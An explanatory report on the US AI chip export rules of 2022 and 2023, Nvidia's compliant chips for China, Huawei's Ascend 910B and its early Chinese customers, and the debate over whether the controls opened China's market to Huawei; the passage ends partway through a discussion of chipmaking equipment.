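# US AI chip export rules of 2022 and 2023 and the opening of China's market to Huawei's Ascend chips

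## What the 2022 and 2023 rules restricted, and the chips Nvidia made to fit them

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before selling certain processors to buyers in China and some other countries. The United States first imposed such a control on the whole of China in October 2022 and tightened it in October 2023. Both versions cover AI accelerators, the processors that do the calculations for training and running AI models. Most of these accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. In the same period Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, won its first large orders from Chinese internet companies for its own accelerator, the Ascend 910B. Whether the rules opened that market to Huawei is disputed, and the answer depends heavily on what Nvidia could still sell in China and when.

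The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It keeps a list of controlled goods, and a company must apply for a licence to ship a listed item to a restricted destination. This is not formally a ban, but whether BIS grants a licence depends largely on the review policy it attaches to the entry. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

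Before the controls, Nvidia had almost all of the Chinese market for these chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share at "about 95%" in an Associated Press interview that appears in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Huang was arguing for more exports and gave neither a year nor a definition of the market, so his figure shows only roughly where Nvidia started.

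### The letter of August 2022

The restrictions began on 26 August 2022, six weeks before the first general rule, when the US government told Nvidia that it immediately needed a licence to export two of its chips to China or Russia. These were the A100, its main data-center GPU since 2020, and the forthcoming H100. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* quotes the company's statement. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) identifies the notice as an "is informed" letter. BIS rarely uses such letters, which require a particular company to get a licence for exports because of an unacceptable risk of military use. McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, reported that the restrictions also applied to AMD, Nvidia's main US rival.

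Nvidia said the requirement might affect about $400 million of its expected sales to China that quarter. According to Converge Digest, the letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly equalled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. BIS kept these two criteria when it wrote the general rule, which covered only chips that met both.

### October 2022: computing power and interconnect together

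BIS released the rule on 7 October 2022, and its entry for AI chips, numbered 3A090, took effect on 21 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified it on grounds of national security and human rights: China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its citizens. A digital chip fell under 3A090 only if it met two conditions at once:

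- an aggregate transfer rate, counting both directions and every connection except those to working memory, of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more; and
- a score of 4,800 or more, where the score is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip processes. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length puts different modes on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits score 4,800, as do 300 trillion at 16 bits. BIS used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, excluding the higher figures advertised for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

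The first condition covered interconnect bandwidth because developers divide the training of a large model among thousands of chips. These chips constantly exchange partial results, so a slow connection leaves them idle.

The thresholds nearly match the A100's specifications. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists that chip at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4% above the performance threshold. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) puts the A100's NVLink, Nvidia's chip-to-chip connection, at 600 GB/s, equal to the bandwidth threshold.

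For chips that met both conditions, BIS reviewed most license applications under a presumption of denial. A companion entry, 4A090, covered computers and circuit boards that contained such a chip, so a seller could not avoid the rule by shipping the chip inside a finished server. BIS also extended its jurisdiction to certain chips made abroad with US technology or software.

A chip needed a licence under 3A090 only if it met both conditions, so the rule set no limit on computing power for chips with a transfer rate below 600 GB/s. Nvidia responded with the A800 and then the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the silicon as basically identical to the originals, with the interconnect cut back. The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific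 simulation but very little for AI.

The A800 dates from November 2022, about a month after the rule. According to technology24foryou (2023), a blog that reposts technology news, Nvidia told The Verge that month that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second phrase addresses the wording of 3A090, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden transfer rate, so a software limit alone would not have been enough. The H800 had followed by October 2023. Its score of about 15,800 was more than three times the threshold, but it was legal to sell because its links were slower.

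### October 2023: computing power alone, or computing power per square millimetre

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security set new chip thresholds. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives two reasons for them, one of which was that some chips outside the October 2022 definition offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The A800 and H800 are the obvious examples. Later events support the point, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, used software techniques that made up for the slower connections.

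The other reason was that a buyer who could not buy one large processor might buy several smaller ones, each below the 4,800 threshold, and combine them to get the same power. An official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* called these "chiplet workarounds".

BIS dealt with the first problem by deleting the interconnect condition. The new text of 3A090 contains no transfer-rate parameter, and the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), announces its removal. Confusingly, BIS tells one commenter in the rule's preamble (in its reply to "Topic 21") that it is keeping the parameter, but the control text binds exporters.

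For the second problem BIS introduced a new measure, performance density, alongside a tidier version of the old score. The technical notes define the two as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area (in mm²)

TPP stands for total processing performance. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is the basic operation of a neural network. The factor of 2 reflects the industry's practice of counting each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several modes, the highest TPP counts, and if it has several processing units, their TPPs add up.

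A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. "Applicable" die area is the total area of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced processes. A designer therefore cannot lower the performance density by packaging a fast processor with a large piece of older, cheaper silicon.

With these two quantities BIS set up two tiers:

- **3A090.a** covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.
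- **3A090.b** covers a chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

To see how the density test works, suppose a company sells a 300 mm² chip with a TPP of 2,000. Under the October 2022 rule, the company could have shipped the chip to China with any interconnect, and three of these chips would have had a combined TPP of 6,000, more than an A100. With a density of about 6.7 (2,000 ÷ 300), the chip falls under 3A090.a in the October 2023 rule, as the A100 does.

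Under the new rule, a chip with a TPP below 1,600 did not need a licence under 3A090. Between 1,600 and 2,400, a chip had to keep its density under 3.2, which requires more than 500 mm² of silicon at the bottom of that range and about 750 mm² at the top. From 2,400 up to 4,800, the density had to be under 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 mm². The A100 and H100 dies measure 826 and 814 mm², already close to the largest that chipmakers can print in one piece. So in practice, an ordinary single-die data-center chip could reach a TPP just short of 2,400 without a licence, and only with a very large die.

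Two provisions softened the rule. The first exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers and had a TPP below 4,800, which kept most gaming, laptop, phone and car chips out of 3A090. The second, License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing), created a notification procedure for what officials called "gray-zone" chips. Exporters could use it for data-center chips in 3A090.b and for consumer chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the most powerful gaming cards, but not for data-center chips in 3A090.a.

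An exporter using the procedure for China needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then had 25 calendar days to review the sale. If no agency objected, the exporter received a confirmation number on the twenty-fifth day and could ship. If one did, the exporter had to apply for a licence instead. Sales for military use or to military users did not qualify for the exception.

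The rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, with a presumption of approval for many of them, and to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS made these changes after learning from public reporting that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. On the day it issued the rule, BIS also added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, to the Entity List, which names organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. Huawei had been on the list since 2019.

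### Five Nvidia chips under the two tests

The table applies both tests to the chips that mattered most in China. The A100 and H100 figures are from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* and *Otus Supercomputer*. The H20 figures are from *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026); Nvidia designed that chip after the second rule. The A800 and H800 rows use the computing power and die area of the A100 and H100, and the H20 row assumes the same 814 mm² die as Nvidia's other Hopper-generation chips. TPP is the 16-bit speed times 16.

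| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Interconnect (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 600 | Licence required | Licence required (3A090.a) |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Below 600 | No licence | Licence required (3A090.a) |
| H100 | 989.4 | 15,830 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence required | Licence required (3A090.a) |
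| H800 | 989.4 | 15,830 | 814 | 19.4 | Below 600 | No licence | Licence required (3A090.a) |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

Export Compliance Daily reported that officials had told reporters the new density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. Both chips do exceed the threshold of 5.92, but they would be restricted without it, because each has a TPP above 4,800 and the interconnect condition is gone. The density threshold matters mainly for smaller chips and for any future attempt to split the same computing power across several chips.

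Nvidia reversed the A800's design in the H20. It kept the H100's full 900 GB/s interconnect, which the October 2023 rule no longer restricted, and cut the computing power to about 15% of the H100's. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just over 1% below the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.91 is below 3.2, the other threshold that would have put it in 3A090.b. It is very nearly the most powerful single-die chip that the thresholds allow. It initially needed neither a licence nor a notification, but the US government later imposed a licence requirement on it.

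Neither rule limited a GPU's memory, and the H20 has more and faster memory than the standard H100, with 96 gigabytes at 4.0 terabytes per second against 80 gigabytes at 3.35. Training a large model depends above all on raw computing power, which the H20 lacks. Running a finished model often depends more on how fast the chip can read the model's parameters from memory, so the H20 was much less diminished for that job than its TPP suggests.

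### The order of 23 October 2023 and the replacement chips

BIS announced the second rule on 17 October 2023 and scheduled it to take effect on 17 November. In a securities filing that day, Nvidia (2023) named seven products that the new thresholds covered: the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. The A800 and H800, which Nvidia had created for China, had been legal to export there for about a year at most.

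On 23 October 2023 the US government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for data-center products with a TPP of 4,800 or more was "effective immediately", instead of after thirty days. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) lists the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S among them, but not the L40 or the RTX 4090. Nvidia's filing gave no reason for the change, and Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

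Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had filled its 2023 orders and was trying to deliver some 2024 orders before the mid-November date. The order of 23 October ended that opportunity for the chips Chinese customers most wanted. Nvidia told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong. That forecast was about its total revenue, and waiting could still have hurt Chinese buyers.

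Details of three replacement chips were public before the end of 2023. These were the H20 and two chips from Nvidia's Ada Lovelace generation, the L20 and L2. Del Sozzo and colleagues identify them as the top performers among the GPUs that Nvidia could export under the 3A090.a and 3A090.b thresholds, which a January 2025 rule repeated, and say that Nvidia designed them mainly for export. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said at the October announcement that the administration planned to update the rules "at least annually", so a Chinese company that built its systems around the H20 or the other new chips risked losing access to them at the next revision. From 23 October 2023 until the new chips reached customers, Nvidia could ship none of its leading AI accelerators to China without a licence.

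## Huawei's Ascend 910B and its first large Chinese customers in 2023

Huawei was already delivering a rival accelerator, the Ascend 910B, to at least one large internet company when the order of 23 October 2023 stopped Nvidia's shipments. The chip's history begins with earlier US controls on Huawei itself. Those controls at first helped Nvidia.

### From the Ascend 910 to the 910B

Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 on 23 August 2019 and called it the world's most powerful AI processor (Huawei, 2019). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, manufactured it on a 7-nanometre process, then among the most advanced available. Huawei was already on the Entity List, but the listing did not yet cover most foreign-made chips. In 2020 BIS extended the restriction to chips made for Huawei abroad with US technology, which covered TSMC because its factories use US equipment. TSMC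 has said that it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 (*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, Reuters report in Claims Journal, 2025).

Just before the cut-off, the Chinese Communist Party had ordered government agencies and many state-owned enterprises to stop using foreign technology within three years, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Huawei could not meet the demand, and CSIS concludes that Nvidia benefited. US controls may therefore have contributed to Nvidia's dominance in China before 2022. Software also contributed, because existing AI projects relied on Nvidia's programming tools, according to a November 2023 Reuters explainer carried by TechCentral.

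Huawei then redesigned the chip. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reconstructed the new design from technical documents for the chips and the servers that contain them. The 910B has 20 to 25 active cores, down from 30 to 32 in the 910, but the cores run faster and each has a second vector unit for calculations that do not fit the main matrix unit. The best 910B model has a peak 16-bit speed of 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 320 trillion for the best 910. CSET attributes 40 trillion of the increase to the faster clock, 20 trillion to the added vector units, and 20 trillion to Huawei counting vector operations in the 910B's figure but not in the 910's.

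The 910B first appeared in documentation in October 2022, and CSET thinks it unlikely that Huawei marketed it to outsiders before early 2023. Such a redesign takes years, so Huawei must have started well before BIS released the October 2022 rule. The rule therefore does not explain why Huawei made the 910B, though it may have affected who bought it.

### Who made the dies

Analysts at first credited SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, with making the 910B. CSET names only SMIC, and says the chip is believed to use its 7-nanometre process. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reports on photographs of the silicon, which confirm that the 910B was redesigned and differs greatly from the TSMC-made 910. The article says only that SMIC "allegedly" manufactured the new die.

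Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (October 2024) reported, citing unnamed people, that the Canadian research firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei accelerator and found a 910B made by TSMC. A short notice from TechInsights (2025) has since confirmed that the firm analysed the 910B's package and die, but does not name the manufacturer. Reuters' unnamed sources said the die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Claims Journal reports that TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the TechInsights finding and that the Commerce Department opened an investigation.

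The companies' statements conflict with this account. Sophgo said that it had "never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden administration adds 16 new companies to entity list*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* reports that Huawei told Bloomberg the 910B does not exist. That is hard to believe, since Reuters had found driver and firmware guides for the chip on Huawei's own website in August 2023. The US government's official position is more cautious than the press reports. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security lists Sophgo and its affiliates partly because they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei", but does not say that any diversion took place.

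Unnamed government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND put the number at nearly 3 million and said that they "likely" reached Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives 2.9 million and says Huawei used them while SMIC struggled to start production.

So TSMC very likely made a substantial share of the dies. The number is less certain, and none of these sources shows which company made the dies in the chips that Huawei delivered in 2023. This matters for interpreting those early sales, because a 910B with a SMIC die is evidence of Chinese manufacturing ability, while one with a TSMC die is evidence that Huawei got around the controls.

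### The 910B compared with Nvidia's chips

Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B, as *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* notes, so the figures below come from other documentation. CSET gives the speeds of the 910B1, 910B3 and 910B4 and the memory of all four 910B versions. *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training models with Ascend chips, gives the speed of the 910B2 and the memory of the A100 and A800. TPP is again the 16-bit speed times 16.

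| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Software platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B1 | 400 | 6,400 | 64 | 1,600 | CANN |
| Ascend 910B2 | 376 | 6,016 | 64 | 1,600 | CANN |
| Ascend 910B3 | 313 | 5,008 | 64 | 1,600 | CANN |
| Ascend 910B4 | 280 | 4,480 | 32 | 800 | CANN |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 80 | 2,039 | CUDA |
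| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 | CUDA |

Under the October 2022 rule, Nvidia could have sold a chip like the 910B in China if its chip-to-chip links were slow enough. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* cites an estimate of 392 GB/s for the 910B's links, well below the 600 GB/s threshold. Nvidia could legally sell the A800, which had about the same computing power, under the same rule.

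All four 910B models would fall under 3A090.a, the stricter tier of the October 2023 rule, so selling such chips to China would require a licence. Three of the four exceed the TPP threshold of 4,800, though the 910B3 does so only if its vector units are counted. *Ascend to Science* (2026) counts only the matrix units and lists the 910B at 294.9 trillion operations per second, and *AscendFHE* (2026) gives 295 for the 910B3. On that basis the TPP is about 4,720, just under the threshold, but the chip still exceeds the separate density threshold of 5.92. Epoch AI, a research group, puts each of the two logic dies in the later Ascend 910C at about 665 mm², and CSIS reports that these are 910B dies. With that die area, a TPP of 4,720 gives a density of 7.1, and even the 910B4 comes to 6.7.

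From late October 2023, Huawei could offer Chinese customers a class of chip that its US competitors could not. Nvidia's H20 has 37% to 53% of the 910B's peak computing power, depending on the 910B version.

The ranking reverses for memory speed, which matters most for running finished models. The H20 reads data two and a half times as fast as the best 910B models, and the A100 is about 27% faster than the 910B. *MindVL* lists the 910B at 1,800 GB/s, which would narrow the A100's lead to 13%. To stay fully busy, the 910B1 has to perform 250 operations on each byte it reads, compared with about 153 for the A100, so it will spend more of its time waiting for data on many tasks.

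Software widened the gap between peak and actual performance. Teams usually train models in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each operation to a routine that Nvidia or its customers have tuned for Nvidia's chips through CUDA. Those routines do not run on Ascend chips. Huawei's platform, CANN, needs an equivalent for each, and the team has to write any that are missing and fix any that are slow. *MindVL* found that simply adapting CUDA-based frameworks to Ascend brought high costs and lost performance, and its developers built their own framework.

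Switching to Ascend was a large project for a company with years of CUDA code. CSIS compares it to Google's move from Nvidia's chips to its own, which took two to three years to bring benefits. CSIS also cites a Financial Times report of September 2024 in which even Huawei employees called the Ascend software "difficult and unstable to use". The software is unlikely to have been better a year earlier, when the first large orders were placed. The market researcher TrendForce, in an analysis published by TechPowerUp, judged the 910B slightly slower than the A800 and said that the differences from CUDA made it less efficient in use.

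### Baidu's order of August 2023

Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, had trained its Ernie language model mainly on A100s. On 7 November 2023 Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that Baidu had ordered 910Bs. The Hans India carries the full report as *Baidu placed AI chip order from Huawei in shift away from Nvidia* (2023). One source said that Baidu had ordered 1,600 chips for 200 servers in August, and that Huawei had delivered more than 60% of them, about 1,000, by October. The other valued the order at about 450 million yuan ($61.83 million) and said that Huawei was to deliver the rest by the end of the year. Baidu and Huawei did not respond to Reuters.

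The order works out at roughly 280,000 yuan ($39,000) per chip, though Reuters does not say whether the price included the servers. Reuters called the order "tiny" next to the thousands of chips that leading Chinese technology companies had historically bought from Nvidia. CSIS calculates that Nvidia's sales to China were more than $9 billion in the year to 31 October 2023. Baidu's order equals less than 0.7% of that total, which covers every customer and includes chips with little use in AI.

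Baidu turned to Huawei in August 2023, when it could still buy Nvidia's best legal chips, the A800 and H800, so losing access to them was not the reason. BIS did not restrict those chips until October 2023. CSIS cites reporting that they were so close to the restricted originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling.

Baidu may well have ordered the Ascend chips because it expected BIS to tighten its export rules. Companies widely anticipated new limits in the summer of 2023, and a Reuters source said that Baidu was preparing for "a future where they may no longer be able to purchase from Nvidia". If this was the reason, US policy influenced the order before the October 2023 rule came out. The October 2022 rule had already shown that Washington was willing to cut off a chip Baidu depended on.

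But the only source for this motive is one unnamed person, and the purchase had other plausible reasons. Nvidia's chips were scarce worldwide, so a second supplier was useful whatever BIS did. According to Huawei's website, Baidu and Huawei had worked since 2020 to make Baidu's AI platform run on Huawei hardware, and in August 2023 they announced closer work on Ernie. Baidu could therefore switch more easily than most companies. Beijing was also urging companies to buy Chinese technology, although Reuters mentions this pressure only for state-owned firms, and Baidu is private.

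The order shows that Baidu, a major Nvidia customer, was willing to buy an alternative from Huawei while Nvidia's chips were still available. One purchase of this size cannot show that Baidu was leaving Nvidia, or that it would have bought nothing from Huawei without the export controls.

### Other buyers and the stock of Nvidia chips

The other publicly documented early customer is iFlytek, a speech-recognition and AI company. In August 2023 its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said that Huawei had produced a GPU "basically the same as Nvidia's A100", and in October a senior vice president, Jiang Tao, told investors that the 910B was "comparable". But iFlytek was hardly a neutral judge, since it and Huawei had launched a machine containing 910Bs that August, according to a TrendForce note reproduced in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Baidu*. iFlytek had also been on the Entity List since 2019,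 so it had far less choice of supplier than Baidu.

CSET also names Tencent as a buyer and notes that Huawei rented out 910Bs through its own cloud service. It is less clear whether state-backed computing centres bought the chip. CSET links centres in Changsha, Chongqing and Guizhou to a server with first-generation Ascend 910s, one model of which is confusingly named "910 B". This is evidence that Huawei had government-backed demand before the 2022 rule, but not that these centres bought the newer 910B.

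The best total for the period comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in January 2024 that major Chinese internet companies had ordered at least 5,000 910Bs, including 1,600 ordered by Baidu (Asia Business Daily, *Major Chinese Players like Baidu Flock to Domestic Chips*). The Journal relied on unnamed sources (*Chinese companies reportedly turning to Huawei for AI chips*, 2024).

Chinese companies held far more Nvidia chips than the number of 910Bs in the orders the Journal counted. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek and its parent company alone had 10,000 A100s and 10,000 H800s, four times that number. CSIS cites this estimate, which also rests on anonymous sources. Nvidia could ship H800s freely for only "nearly 7 months", according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, and buyers who expected new limits had reason to order early. It is unknown how much of the $9 billion in sales was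 stockpiled, but these stocks let companies keep training on Nvidia hardware after October 2023 and made a move to Huawei less urgent.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the early start of the second rule put about $5 billion of Nvidia's Chinese orders for 2024 at risk, a figure repeated in a headline on Asia Financial's *Huawei Supplying AI Chips to China’s Baidu in Blow to Nvidia*. That is about 80 times the value of Baidu's order from Huawei. Even with the new rule imminent, Chinese buyers were planning to spend far more on Nvidia's chips than they are known to have spent on the 910B.

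### Nvidia names Huawei as a competitor

On 21 February 2024, Nvidia named Huawei as a competitor in its annual report for the first time (Cherney and Nellis, 2024, *Nvidia identifies Huawei as top competitor for the first time in filing*). The filing lists Huawei in four of its five groups of competitors: AI chips and other accelerators, cloud companies that design their own hardware, processors based on Arm's designs, and networking (NVIDIA, 2024). Nvidia also wrote of the export controls, "Our competitive position has been harmed".

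Chinese state media reported that Nvidia had called Huawei its "biggest competitor". Radio Free Asia's *Did NVIDIA describe Huawei as its ‘biggest competitor’?* rated this claim misleading because Nvidia's filing lists Huawei among its competitors without ranking them. The filing also names Alibaba and Baidu, which had appeared in earlier reports. Companies include such lists to warn investors about risks, and Nvidia gave no figure for sales lost to Huawei.

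Nvidia disclosed that China's share of its data-center revenue had dropped to a "mid-single-digit percentage", from as much as 25% in earlier quarters, according to Fortune's *Nvidia just indicated perhaps its biggest competitor in China* (2024). Sales to China fell proportionally less than that share, because Nvidia's worldwide data-center revenue more than tripled that fiscal year, to $47.5 billion. The drop also came just after the order of 23 October had halted shipments of Nvidia's main products for China, so Nvidia probably lost most of the revenue because it was not allowed to ship those chips, rather than because customers preferred Huawei's.

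## Three readings of how the rules affected competition

Nvidia and much of the US chip industry blame the export rules for Huawei's gains in China. BIS replied that it had seen the risk and that national security came first. Outside supporters of the controls add that Beijing would have pushed Huawei's chips in any case. Some of those supporters also complain that for a year after October 2022, the United States gave Chinese companies a strong reason to replace Nvidia while still letting them buy chips almost as good as the restricted ones.

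### The case that the rules handed Huawei its customers

Jensen Huang has argued for years that bans help Nvidia's Chinese rivals. On an earnings call in 2025 he said that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad". He reasons that Chinese companies that can buy US chips come to depend on US technology, while a ban forces Chinese chipmakers to improve, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He told Congress much the same on 1 December 2026. By then he had said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, which he called a direct result of the controls, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang puts the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, so he has an obvious commercial interest in the argument.

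In its comments on the October 2023 rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024) explains more fully how the harm is supposed to happen. It has an interest too, because its members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue.

The SIA argues that if the United States controls only the most advanced products, a chipmaker in the restricted country gains a small protected market, but reaching the frontier takes investments that the SIA calls "daunting". So the chipmaker remains a "follower", selling cheaper chips at home and improving slowly. Its gap with the frontier may persist as long as the technology keeps advancing.

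The SIA adds that if the controls also cover "lower performance items", the local supplier's market grows, and the larger market "justifies a lot more investment". The SIA draws this conclusion about older "legacy" chips, but it reasonably extends to AI accelerators, because by October 2023 the A100 was a three-year-old design with less than a third of the H100's computing power. Once BIS restricted the A800, a Chinese company that wanted a new chip of that class had few legal options besides Chinese suppliers. Huawei could then spread the cost of designing chips and writing software over more buyers.

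The SIA's other mechanism is design-out, in which customers remove US products from their systems to avoid the risk of present or future US controls. Even customers who can still buy legally do this, because they worry about "tainting" their own products with US parts and about delays caused by rules "that they cannot fully understand". Before the 2022 rule, Douglas Fuller had argued in China Leadership Monitor that wider sanctions make Chinese and foreign companies more willing to help China develop substitutes.

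There is little direct evidence of design-out in AI chips. The SIA cites a count in which Chinese manufacturers won 47.25% of the equipment tenders that Chinese chip factories issued from January to August 2023, but the count covers chipmaking tools, not chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that a recent Huawei phone has 33 components from Chinese sources and only 5 from elsewhere. But Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, so its choices are weak evidence of how customers who were free to buy American parts behaved.

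The SIA's last premise is that chip companies pay for research out of revenue, so if they lose their revenue from China, they will eventually lose their technical lead as well. China accounted for 35% of US chip sales in 2022. The Commerce Department conceded in December 2023 that export controls might leave companies with less to spend on research.

Within days of the October 2023 announcement, TrendForce had predicted a shift to Chinese chips. Its *New Sanctions to Slash China’s Demand for High-End AI Servers* (2023) predicted that ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent would stockpile Nvidia chips at first, and that large Chinese companies would speed up work on their own chips over the longer term. It also pointed to Huawei's investment in a local ecosystem around Ascend.

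According to TrendForce's *Huawei May Emerge as a Winner as the U.S. Tightens Export Restrictions* (2023), the brokerage Nomura Securities thought Huawei might gain the most because it could design and make advanced chips inside China, while most Chinese GPU companies were under sanctions. BIS had just put two of those companies, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List, and both relied mainly on TSMC. The October 2023 measures therefore hampered some of Huawei's Chinese competitors as well as its American one. Other Chinese companies might also gain. According to a TrendForce release on Business Wire, Baidu planned to use the 910B alongside its own Kunlunxin chips, and Alibaba was also developing chips.

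The best reply to this account is that it starts too late. Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that Huawei was ready to challenge Nvidia in China in 2020, before the United States cut it off from TSMC. Allen thinks that without export controls, Chinese companies might plausibly have adopted Ascend chips widely already. If so, Huawei could have won these customers anyway, and it may have lost more sales because of US controls as a whole than it gained from them.

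This does not fully answer Nvidia's argument, because Washington could have kept TSMC from supplying Huawei and still let Nvidia sell to Baidu.

Allen's reply about revenue is stronger. Demand for Nvidia's chips has exceeded supply since 2022, so any chip it did not sell to China went to a buyer elsewhere, usually in the United States. While that shortage lasts, losing Chinese customers should cost Nvidia little revenue. The SIA's premise may still hold for its other members, since few of them have more orders than they can fill.

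### The case that the cost was foreseen and worth paying

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had answered an early form of the industry's warning three months before the SIA filed its comments. In the preamble to the October 2023 rule, BIS responded to comments on the October 2022 rule, one of them from a member of Congress whose constituent had said that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American products. BIS replied that it shared concerns about controls that "create an unlevel playing field for U.S. products and companies" and that it meant to keep its own controls as focused as possible.

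Another commenter wrote that the 2022 rule had given China's suppliers of chipmaking materials a significant boost. BIS said it was aware that Chinese companies might "try to fill potential new voids in the market". In its defence, it wrote that it had targeted "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations needed but that were "not indigenously manufactured in China". By this logic, controlling such an item denies China the capability until a substitute appears. BIS also wrote that economic objections in general "cannot deter" it from protecting national security.

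So BIS did foresee, at least in outline, that US companies would lose customers. But it wrote these replies in October 2023, so they do not show what it expected a year earlier. It also did not estimate how many customers the companies would lose.

BIS also left an important objection unanswered. A commenter argued that China's military mostly used older chips and that, if it needed better ones for AI, China could probably make them, though slowly and at significant cost. BIS replied that advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers used in weapons design, but did not address whether China could make them.

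By then, AI accelerators may also no longer have been a gateway item. Huawei was already delivering 910Bs, and if SMIC made their dies, which is uncertain, China was manufacturing a rough equivalent of the A100 itself.

BIS and the SIA disagree most sharply about how far behind to keep China. The SIA wants controls that stay at the cutting edge. BIS described its October 2022 rule as consistent with the approach of National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, who had rejected the older policy of staying "only a couple of generations ahead". Sullivan's approach calls for fixed thresholds, and a chip just above a fixed threshold falls further behind the newest chips every year. The controls were therefore bound to reach the "lower performance" products that worry the SIA, although BIS did say that it would revisit the thresholds over time.

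Outside analysts have made a stronger case that opening China's market to Huawei was an acceptable result of the rules. One of its two main premises is that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency regardless of what BIS did. The Communist Party's order to state bodies to drop foreign technology is good evidence for this because it predates the chip rules. CSIS reports that in March 2023 the Chinese government gave Huawei and SMIC central roles in a new programme for semiconductor self-reliance. This is also often cited, but it is weaker evidence because the programme came five months after the October 2022 rule and may have been partly a response to it.

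The other premise is that Huawei cannot make enough chips to exploit the opening, because the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment. China has never received the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light and come only from the Dutch company ASML. SMIC has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more errors.

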